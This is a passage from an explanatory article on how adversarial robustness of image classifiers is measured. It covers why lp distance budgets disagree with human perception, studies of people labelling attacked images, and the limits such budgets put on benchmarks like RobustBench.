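# Measuring image similarity for robustness: why no single distance matches human perception, and what Wasserstein distance and mutual information offer

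## Why does a robustness test need a measure of similarity?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "container ship" or "golden retriever". It is adversarially robust if it keeps the right label when somebody deliberately makes a small change to the picture. To test for this, researchers need a rule for what counts as small. For more than a decade most of them have used the ℓp distances, which compare two pictures pixel by pixel and often don't match how similar the pictures look to people. Proposed replacements include Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of brightness needed to turn one picture into the other, and mutual information, which measures how much knowing one picture reduces uncertainty about the other.

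### Pictures as lists of numbers

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A grey picture has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has colour pictures of 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Pictures from ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 classes, usually reach the classifier at 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Image files commonly store each number as a level from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest change a file can hold is 1/255. Two pictures of the same size are then two points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the distance between them can serve as a measure of how similar they are.

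An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within some limit, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such inputs for image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained the weakness using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker shifts every number by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the picture has n numbers and the weights have average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the size of the picture even though no number changes by more than ε. When ε is 1/255, the total moves by about 12m for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 590m for an ImageNet picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks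 behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph with a shift the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

A robustness test has to limit how much an attacker can change a picture. Otherwise the attacker could swap a picture of a dog for one of a lion, and a classifier that returned "lion" would be right. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a test where the limit was too loose. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could shift each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly, so the attack used in that test must have been weak.

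The limit is part of the threat model, which states how an attacker may change an input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, defines the threat model as a set of allowed changes, typically chosen so that none of them alters the true label. In nearly all work, this set is a ball containing every image within distance ε of the original, where ε is the attacker's budget. RobustBench also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights.

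### Four ways to count a change

A greyscale picture has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. An attacker changes these values to 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so the differences are 0, 0.3, 0 and −0.4.

- ℓ0 counts the values that changed: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
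- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

The ℓp distances get their shared name from one formula. For any p of at least 1, it raises the size of each difference to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root. ℓ∞ is the limit of this formula as p grows. ℓ0 is named the same way but doesn't use the formula; it counts the differences that aren't zero.

Suppose the attacker had instead shifted all four pixels by 0.2. The distances would be 4 under ℓ0, 0.8 under ℓ1, 0.4 under ℓ2 and 0.2 under ℓ∞. This change is larger than the previous one under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so even distances from the same family can rank two changes differently.

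The gap widens at realistic sizes. Two common limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, and neither ball contains the other. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 stays inside the ℓ∞ ball, but its ℓ2 distance is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a single number by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows.

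### Searching the ball, and training against the search

The standard method of attack is projected gradient descent, which repeats three steps:

1. Compute, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error.
2. Shift the numbers a small distance in the harmful direction.
3. If the result has left the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.

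For an ℓ∞ ball, Mądry and colleagues write one round of the attack as x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where L is the error, ∇L its gradient with respect to the picture, α the step size and Π the projection. This projection only clips each number back into its permitted range, as the attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) does. If a pixel started at level 100 and may change by at most 8 levels, clipping changes a value of 109 to 108.

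Such a search could miss a worse point elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar error values. The researchers took this as evidence, though not proof, that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

Adversarial training attacks the training images during training, so that the network learns from the attacked versions. The aim is to find the weights that minimise the average of the worst error inside each image's ball. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with a budget of 8 levels. It labelled 87.3% of untouched test images correctly, and 45.8% after a twenty-step attack.

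Attack-based tests estimate robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the strongest available attack within the budget. The estimate can be too high but not too low, because a better attack might break more images, and computing the exact worst case is intractable in general. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each of which tries the images that the previous ones failed to break. On its CIFAR-10 leaderboard under ℓ∞, an ordinarily trained network falls from 94.78% accuracy to 0.0%, while the model from Mądry's group keeps 44.04% and the top entry keeps 73.71%.

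Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no image within the ball changes the classifier's answer, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with such a proof. One network on the same leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and still labels 32.64% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. This certainty comes with low accuracy on unmodified images, only 44.73% of which the network labels correctly.

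### Why the ℓp distances became standard

Few researchers have defended ℓp distances as a model of human sight. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and left constructing a good one to future work. They built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because most existing work used one of the three and the defence they wanted to break had claimed security under two of them. They also cited earlier work for the view that ℓp distances are reasonable approximations of perceptual distance. Mądry and colleagues wanted their set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, but they also used the ℓ∞ ball and suggested richer notions of similarity for later research.

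Simple distances such as ℓ1 do have a practical advantage: projecting onto their budgets takes little computation, which matters because an attack projects at every step. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested attacks with an ℓ1 budget plus a cap on the change to any one number. Projecting onto that joint set during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping the finished result. Even for this more complicated set, the projection needs only a search over a single variable. A distance without a fast projection is at a serious disadvantage, however well it matches human perception.

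An ℓ∞ ball also makes robustness easier to prove. It gives every number in the picture its own interval, and a verifier can carry those intervals through the network layer by layer and check whether any other label could score highest. If everyone attacks within the same ball, the scores of different defences are also comparable, which Shirian and colleagues give as the merit of the convention.

Habit also influences how researchers measure similarity. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe that researchers regularly default to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without investigating the choice, and often set ε arbitrarily after looking at a few altered pictures. They tested values of p from 1 to 2 and found that values between 1.3 and 1.5, which hardly anyone uses, gave the best compromise between confining changes to few pixels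 and making them vary smoothly across the picture.

Robustness tests still conventionally measure similarity by ℓp distance. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's four attack tracks, and every track limits attacks to an ℓp ball.

| Test set | Distance | Budget ε | Models | Mean accuracy, untouched images | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
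| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

New papers still use the same values. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) proposes a defence and uses 8/255 unless it states otherwise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues compare robust classifiers with human observers. They use four ImageNet models trained and tested at 4/255, the best of which keeps 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Papers on certified robustness have their own standard radii, some of them smaller because it is harder to prove that no attack can succeed than to show that particular attacks fail. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial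 Distillation* (2026) uses ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 1/255 for TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits).

### Three meanings of "similar"

Whether a distance is right or wrong depends on what "similar" means, and the literature has used the term for at least three different things. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they asked what real attackers are free to do.

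Two pictures are *indistinguishable* if a person who compares them cannot tell them apart. This depends on the person as well as the pictures, since someone with more time, or a reason to look for differences, will find more of them.

Two pictures may belong to the *same category*, in which case the change can be obvious as long as the content survives. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the video, put a wide border around it or film it off a television screen. Viewers notice the changes but do not mind, because they can still watch the match.

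A picture may also be *unsuspicious*, meaning that a person who sees it notices nothing odd. Suppose a face-recognition system checks for people banned from a building while guards look out for strange behaviour. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face. The guards have no original to compare it with, so a distance between two pictures can't describe which disguises would work.

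Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their altered images indistinguishable from the originals, and found no compelling example. Attackers often gain from subtlety, but when a subtle change fails they can make a more visible one or start from another picture. Yet indistinguishability is the requirement closest to the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only by a small ℓp distance. Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness overall.

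The usual budgets also rest on different meanings of similarity. Goodfellow and colleagues tied ε to the precision of an 8-bit file, reasoning that a classifier should ignore differences too small for the file to record, so similar images were ones that could not be told apart. For MNIST, however, they used a budget of 0.25, and later work settled on 0.3, which is about 76 of the 255 levels and plainly visible. They defended their MNIST budget by arguing that each pixel in a digit stands for ink or no ink and that people still read the altered digits without difficulty, so similar images were ones in the same category. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 falls somewhere in between. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a study of models that take both pictures and text, uses that budget to attack its pictures and does not claim that the changes are invisible,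 because a close look reveals them in a minority of the pictures.

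## How do ℓp distances disagree with what people see?

A robustness test treats an altered picture as similar to the original if it lies within distance ε of it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split this assumption into two claims that can fail separately. The first is that closeness is *necessary* for similarity, meaning that every picture that looks similar to the original lies within ε of it. The second is that closeness is *sufficient*, meaning that every picture within ε of the original looks similar to it.

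Sharif and colleagues argued that closeness under the usual ℓp distances is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look the same to people. If it isn't necessary, some changes that people would accept fall outside the ℓp ball, the set of images within a fixed distance of the original. An attacker who stays inside the ball misses those changes, and a defence built for the ball doesn't protect against them. If closeness isn't sufficient, the ball contains images that people no longer see as the same thing, and a classifier can be marked wrong for agreeing with people.

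### Similar pictures that are far apart

ℓp distances compare images pixel by pixel, so they are sensitive to movement. If the content moves by one pixel, the distance grows wherever neighbouring pixels differ. For example, moving a 32×32 picture of one-pixel-wide black and white vertical stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A person still sees the same stripes, but all 3,072 colour values change by their full range of 1, so the ℓ2 distance is √3,072, or about 55.43, the largest possible for pictures of this size.

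Photographs vary more gradually than stripes, but moving them still produces large distances. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction, looking for combinations that a classifier would get wrong. In this way they got a classifier to label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Sharif and colleagues measured how far these two altered pictures were from their originals:

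- At least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers had changed.
- The ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43.
- The ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87, out of a possible 1.

Both rotated pictures are roughly thirty times further from their originals than the usual CIFAR-10 budgets allow. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a typical ℓ2 distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, a third of the maximum for their size. For the rotated dog and horse, the distance from the original is at least 29% of the maximum for their size. The comparison is rough because the two test sets differ, but in ℓ2 the rotated horse is about as far from the original horse as one photograph is from another.

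These pictures matter for robustness because classifiers get them wrong. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each picture, and the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 92.6% to 2.8%. To check whether the errors came from the cut-off corners and black gaps that rotation produces, the researchers repeated the test after placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no content was lost. Accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

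Anyone would notice a 30° tilt, so these examples concern similarity in the sense of belonging to the same category. The argument that indistinguishable pictures can be far apart rests instead on much smaller movements, such as the one-pixel shift of the stripes. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes this argument for slight rotations and shifts in general, illustrating it with a handwritten digit.

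### Close pictures that look different

Engstrom and colleagues still accepted that two pictures look alike when they are close enough in some ℓp distance. This must be true for a small enough distance ε, since the pictures are identical at ε = 0. Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 participants in total, to test whether it holds at distances like those in published attacks.

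Because two pictures can be similar in many ways, the researchers asked separate groups of people what each picture showed instead of asking them to rate similarity. If people who see the original and people who see the altered version name different things, the pictures are certainly dissimilar. Each participant labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

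Each study covered one distance and had three groups of people. One group saw untouched test images, another saw adversarial examples that the researchers had made to fool a neural network but not people, and the third saw images altered by a similar distance to fool both the network and people. The networks were the adversarially trained ones from Mądry's research group. The table gives the share of correct labels.

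| Distance | Test set | Size of change | Untouched | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the clearest. A member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, trying to change as few pixels as possible, and changed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. The automated attack changed slightly more, but people read its digits as accurately as the untouched ones. Participants nearly always misread the hand-edited digits but were still confident, with an average rating of 4.19 against 4.47 for untouched digits, which shows that they saw a different digit rather than a damaged one they struggled to read.

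For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the researchers made both sets of altered pictures with nearly the same algorithm. One version kept each picture close to the original on SSIM, an index of structural similarity, and the other pushed it away. Average confidence fell from about 4.4 for untouched pictures to about 3 for those meant to fool people, which suggests that many had become hard to recognise rather than clear pictures of something else. Accuracy also fell, from 91% to 79%, on the ℓ∞ pictures that the researchers had tried to alter subtly.

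These studies have three main limits. The images were only 28×28 or 32×32 pixels, so a few pixels could make up much of the content, although participants also saw enlarged copies. The budgets were also large. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the common CIFAR-10 budget, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the common one. Finally, Sharif and colleagues chose the ℓ2 threshold of 6 themselves, because they had found no published limit for an imperceptible change. They accept that lower thresholds might be sufficient for similarity, but point out that attacks might then fail.

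Labels are still only a proxy for similarity. Someone can recognise a horse and still see that the picture is covered in noise. So although a wrong label is good evidence that two pictures differ, a correct label is only weak evidence that they look the same. The 89% for ordinary ℓ2 attacks means that people could still recognise most of the objects, but it doesn't measure whether they could see the changes.

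### What thousands of dimensions add

Many faint changes can add up to a large ℓ2 distance. If each of the d numbers in a picture changes by ε, the squared changes add up to dε², so the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. Changing every number in an ImageNet picture by 4/255 therefore gives a length of about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for a change twice as large, 8/255, to every number in a CIFAR-10 picture, because the ImageNet picture has many more numbers.

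The same distance can also pay for a conspicuous change in one place. On a 224×224 colour picture, each of these changes has an ℓ2 length of about 19:

- All 150,528 numbers change by about 12/255, which looks like faint noise.
- A 44×44 square, about 4% of the picture, changes by a quarter of the full range.
- About 120 pixels, enough for an 11×11 square, switch from black to white.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry, a change of length 22. They also added random noise of the same length to each original photograph, and they describe this noise as imperceptible. A classifier should ignore the noise and respond to the new object, but an ℓ2 budget either allows both changes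 or forbids both. They expect the same problem in any set of images that contains small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

A small ℓ∞ budget rules out such replacements because no single pixel value can change much, but it still allows a faint pattern across the whole picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random changes of the same size have no meaning to a viewer.

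Gaziv and colleagues measured how much the direction of an image change affects what people see. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories. The researchers estimated that random changes up to an ℓ2 length of 30, or about 20/255 per color value, leave people's answers stable. Changes generated using an ordinary neural network also hardly affected the answers, but with changes generated using an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers at length 30 no longer named the original animal.

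The researchers could also steer people towards a particular wrong answer. With perturbations of the same length, participants chose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph from that category, within the same limit on length, had no such effect. The results changed little when the researchers varied the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time doesn't seem to explain them.

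Geometry explains much of the gap between random and guided changes. A random change of length 30 spreads over 150,528 directions, so its typical component in each is 30/√150,528, or about 0.08. A guided change can put its whole length into a direction that matters to people. Almost every picture in a ball can therefore look like the original while a few look like something else. Random sampling would make the ball seem safe even though it contains the exceptions that an attack searches for.

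### Would a smaller budget help?

The distances in these examples are larger than most benchmarks allow. Gaziv and colleagues describe an ℓ2 limit of 3 as the common choice for adversarial training on ImageNet, but they steered people's answers with perturbations ten times that size. Lowering the limit removes images that people would label differently, but the standard CIFAR-10 limit may still be too large.

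Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the 2,629 test images on which their best model failed under AutoAttack at 8/255, and judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. On 39% of these, the model and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. The evidence is limited because the raters were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4, and some of the images were hard to label even before the attack. Even so, the raters' accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions than on the originals.

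Indistinguishability is a stricter requirement, and the same budget can meet it on some pictures but not on others. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether bird photographs of 224×224 pixels had been altered. Participants mostly missed changes of 1/255 and 2/255. A majority spotted changes of 4/255, the standard ImageNet budget, and over 80% spotted changes of 8/255. But in a user study with photographs of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that detection was no better than chance at 4/255 and only 60.8% accurate at 8/255. The two studies also used different attacks and procedures, so the pictures alone may not explain the gap.

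Attacks with the same budget can also differ greatly in how visible their changes are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because every participant had to pick half the pictures, these percentages are useful for comparing the attacks but aren't detection rates.

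Automated measurements also vary from picture to picture. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, includes measurements with LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance. At 8/255, the average LPIPS distance was 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

A smaller budget also worsens the other failure, because it excludes more pictures that people consider similar. An ℓ2 ball would need a radius of at least 15.83 to include the rotated dog and horse, but Sharif and colleagues produced pictures at a distance of only 6 that people mislabelled 43% of the time. No single radius therefore includes the rotated pictures while excluding the mislabelled ones.

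Sharif and colleagues considered giving each picture its own budget, but this needs either a reliable automatic rule or a person to check every picture. They also considered combining several distances, but found that requiring all of them to be small still excludes the rotated horse if any one of them excludes it, while requiring only one to be small still admits every misleading picture that any of them admits.

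### Would another p help?

Changing p alters the relative weight of large and small changes, but no ℓp distance depends on where the changes are. Scrambling the pixels of two pictures in the same way would leave the distance between them the same for every p. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Changes of the same sizes, scattered across the picture, would leave a 3 with some specks on it, yet for every p both results would be the same ℓp distance from the original. Borji makes the related objection that ℓp distances treat all pixels alike, although those that form edges or belong to the main object matter more to people.

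The choice of p still affects which changes an attack finds. In a 2026 study, Duhme and colleagues attacked nine types of network on four sets of images, raising p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. To make the attacks equally effective, they set ε for each value of p so that the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They then measured how smooth each change was and how sparse, meaning how concentrated in a few pixels. They favoured values of p between 1.3 and 1.5.

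Smoothness increased with p but levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity was greatest at about p = 1.3, although the usual association between ℓ1 and sparse changes would suggest p = 1. This is partly because the researchers had to use a different algorithm at exactly p = 1, and it generally produced less sparse changes than the other algorithm did at p = 1.01.

These results don't show that a p of 1.3 or 1.5 matches human sight, because the study had no human participants. It used sparsity and smoothness instead, which earlier work had linked to how visible a change is. The best p also depended on the network under attack. It was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, and for one transformer it rose from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training. How similar two pictures look to a person can't depend on which network is under attack, so these values describe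 the attacks more than perception. In a behavioural experiment with human participants, no value of p matched what people saw.

Adding a second constraint has a similar limitation. Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any one number within an ℓ1 budget. Compared with uncapped attacks of nearly the same ℓ1 total, the capped attacks had lower peaks and spread over more of the picture. On ImageNet, some caps also reduced LPIPS and another learned distance, though the researchers didn't test whether people noticed any difference. On ordinarily trained networks, the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of an attack's success ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, depending on the attack, the network and the images, so they could not recommend one cap for general use.

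## What goes wrong when models are trained and scored on the wrong ball?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the ball around a training image, and robust accuracy measures how often it does so for test images. Both assume that the original label stays correct throughout the ball. If people would label some images in the ball differently, training pushes the classifier towards wrong answers on them, and robust accuracy counts those answers as correct.

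### Why no budget is safe

Tramèr and colleagues analyse this problem with a labelling oracle, an idealised human judge who gives every image its true label or calls it unrecognisable. In an ordinary adversarial example, altering the image changes the classifier's answer but not the oracle's label. An invariance adversarial example is one where the oracle gives the altered image a different label, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Standard robustness tests search only for the ordinary kind.

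The argument that no budget prevents both errors has four steps:

1. Take an image x. Of all the images that the oracle puts in another class, let x₂ be the closest to x, and call its distance ε*.
2. Suppose the distance disagrees with the oracle around x. Then there is an image x₁ that has the same label as x but lies further away than x₂.
3. If the budget ε is smaller than ε*, x₁ is outside the ball. Training doesn't protect it, and the classifier may get it wrong because of a harmless change.
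4. If ε is larger than ε*, x₂ is inside the ball. A classifier that is robust throughout the ball gives x₂ the label of x, which is wrong.

For example, when 20 changed pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, ε* for that 3 was at most 20 under ℓ0. The same 3 with 30 stray one-pixel specks would still be a 3. A budget of 10 pixels excludes the specked 3, but raising the budget to 30 to include it also includes the 5.

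With a small ball, the classifier may still get x₁ right because of what it learned from other images, but with a large ball it cannot be both robust in the usual sense and correct on x₂. ε* also differs between images, so one budget for a whole test set can be too small for some and too large for others.

The same steps apply beyond ℓp distances, to any distance that sometimes puts a label-changing image closer to the original than a label-preserving one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance without this flaw is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

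### Digits that changed their label

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, which in 2020 was the only image dataset on which networks withstood large perturbation budgets. For each of 100 test digits, they searched the training set for a digit of another class that nearly matched it. They could rotate the training digit by up to 20°, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it or resize it to get a closer match, since none of this changes which digit it is.

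For ℓ∞, they then moved the pixels of the test digit towards the matching digit as far as the budget allowed. For ℓ0, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied combinations of clusters onto the test digit. They chose the result with the help of a generative model, which estimates how plausible an image is as a member of a class. This halved the number of changed pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

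Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them untouched. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of people gave the same new one.

| Distance and budget | Method | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 0% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | Automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
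| ℓ∞, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

These percentages are lower bounds, because failing to find a label-changing image in the ball doesn't prove that none exists. The automated method clearly missed many of these images at 0.4. Even at 0.3, the standard MNIST budget, about a quarter of the hand-edited digits became different digits.

The researchers then gave several networks the digits that people had relabelled. At 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time. The network from Mądry's group, which had trained with exactly this budget, never gave the new label. The usual accuracy measure, which uses the original labels, rates that network 92% accurate under attack at 0.3. The comparison uses few images because most digits kept their label at 0.3. However, every robust network did worse than the ordinary one on all three kinds of altered digit.

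Certification didn't help. One network was proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images generated automatically within this limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60% (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which people often no longer thought was right.

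Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the relabelled digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary network. The training also did harm outside the ball it used, where it gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it was more likely than an undefended network to miss a changed label at that distance.

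A network can ignore such changes and still do well on normal test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task. The true label is the sign of one number, which is always +0.5 or −0.5, so a change of more than 0.5 can reverse the label. A second number is always +1 or −1. In general it has little to do with the label, but in the tidied data used for training and testing the two almost always match. A classifier that reads only the second number is right on nearly all test data and withstands any ℓ∞ change up to 0.99, so it keeps its answer even after a change of 0.6 has reversed the true label. MNIST contains similar shortcuts, such as the number of bright pixels. In general this is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but it is a fairly good one among MNIST's centred and straightened digits.

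More varied training data should remove some of these shortcuts. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the robust networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### A ceiling on the CIFAR-10 benchmark

MNIST is an unusually simple test, and its budgets allow changes large enough to see at a glance. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear with photographs once networks became robust enough. Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255.

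They had set out to learn whether more computing power would solve the benchmark. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. They also modelled how the quality of the synthetic images affects the result. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Their best actual network reached 73.71%. They estimated that getting from there to human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

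Estimated human accuracy was also near 90%. On average, the three human raters gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that had defeated the best network. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. By the same calculation, GPT-4, the fourth rater, would score 85.31%. The researchers concluded that the ceiling exists because some attacked images no longer fit their labels.

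The close match between the two figures is suggestive, but it could be partly luck. The plateau is extrapolated far beyond any trained network, and there were only three raters. The raters also never saw the 7,371 images on which the network kept the original label. If people would give any of those attacked images a different label, they are invariance adversarial examples, and the benchmark counts them as successes. The study could therefore find attacked images that unfairly lower a network's score, but not ones that unfairly raise it.

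The researchers judged 727 images, or 7% of the test set, to be invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one highly confident human, gave it the original label. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Where the network and most of the human raters had agreed on a new label, the benchmark counted the network's answer as wrong.

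This network still holds the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds a filtering step to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Bunzel's July 2026 survey ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so it lists MeanSparse first. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the survey date from 2024. If the best possible score is near 90%, the record is about 16 points below it, compared with 26 points below 100%.

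The benchmark may become less valid as networks improve. Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes computed on adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those computed on ordinary networks. As a network learns to resist meaningless noise, an attack has to rely more on changes that mean something to people. A perturbation budget that leaves an image's true label intact when the target is a weak network can therefore change that label when the target is a robust one.

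### Can training treat the two kinds of change differently?

One response is to keep the ball but stop training the network to give every image inside it the same label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a method, called oracle-aligned adversarial training. The method is meant to help CIFAR-10 networks withstand changes of 16/255, where some attacked images still look like the original class and others have begun to look like something else.

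Ordinary adversarial training works poorly at a budget of 16/255. Doubling the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised one standard method's accuracy under attack at 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7%, but lowered its accuracy on untouched images from 81.1% to 64.9%. The proposed explanation for the loss is that the model gets conflicting training signals, such as having to label an image a frog after the attack has made it look partly like a deer.

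Asking people to label every attacked image during training would be far too slow, so the method uses two substitutes. Up to 12/255 it trains in the ordinary way, on the assumption that such changes are imperceptible. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of attack:

- One attack tries to fool the network while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small. The method assumes that this preserves the label, and trains the network to answer as it does for the original.
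- The other attack has no such restraint and may change the label. Here the target is a blend of the network's answer for the original and its answer for a more heavily altered version. For the frog that is turning into a deer, the target can be partly "deer".

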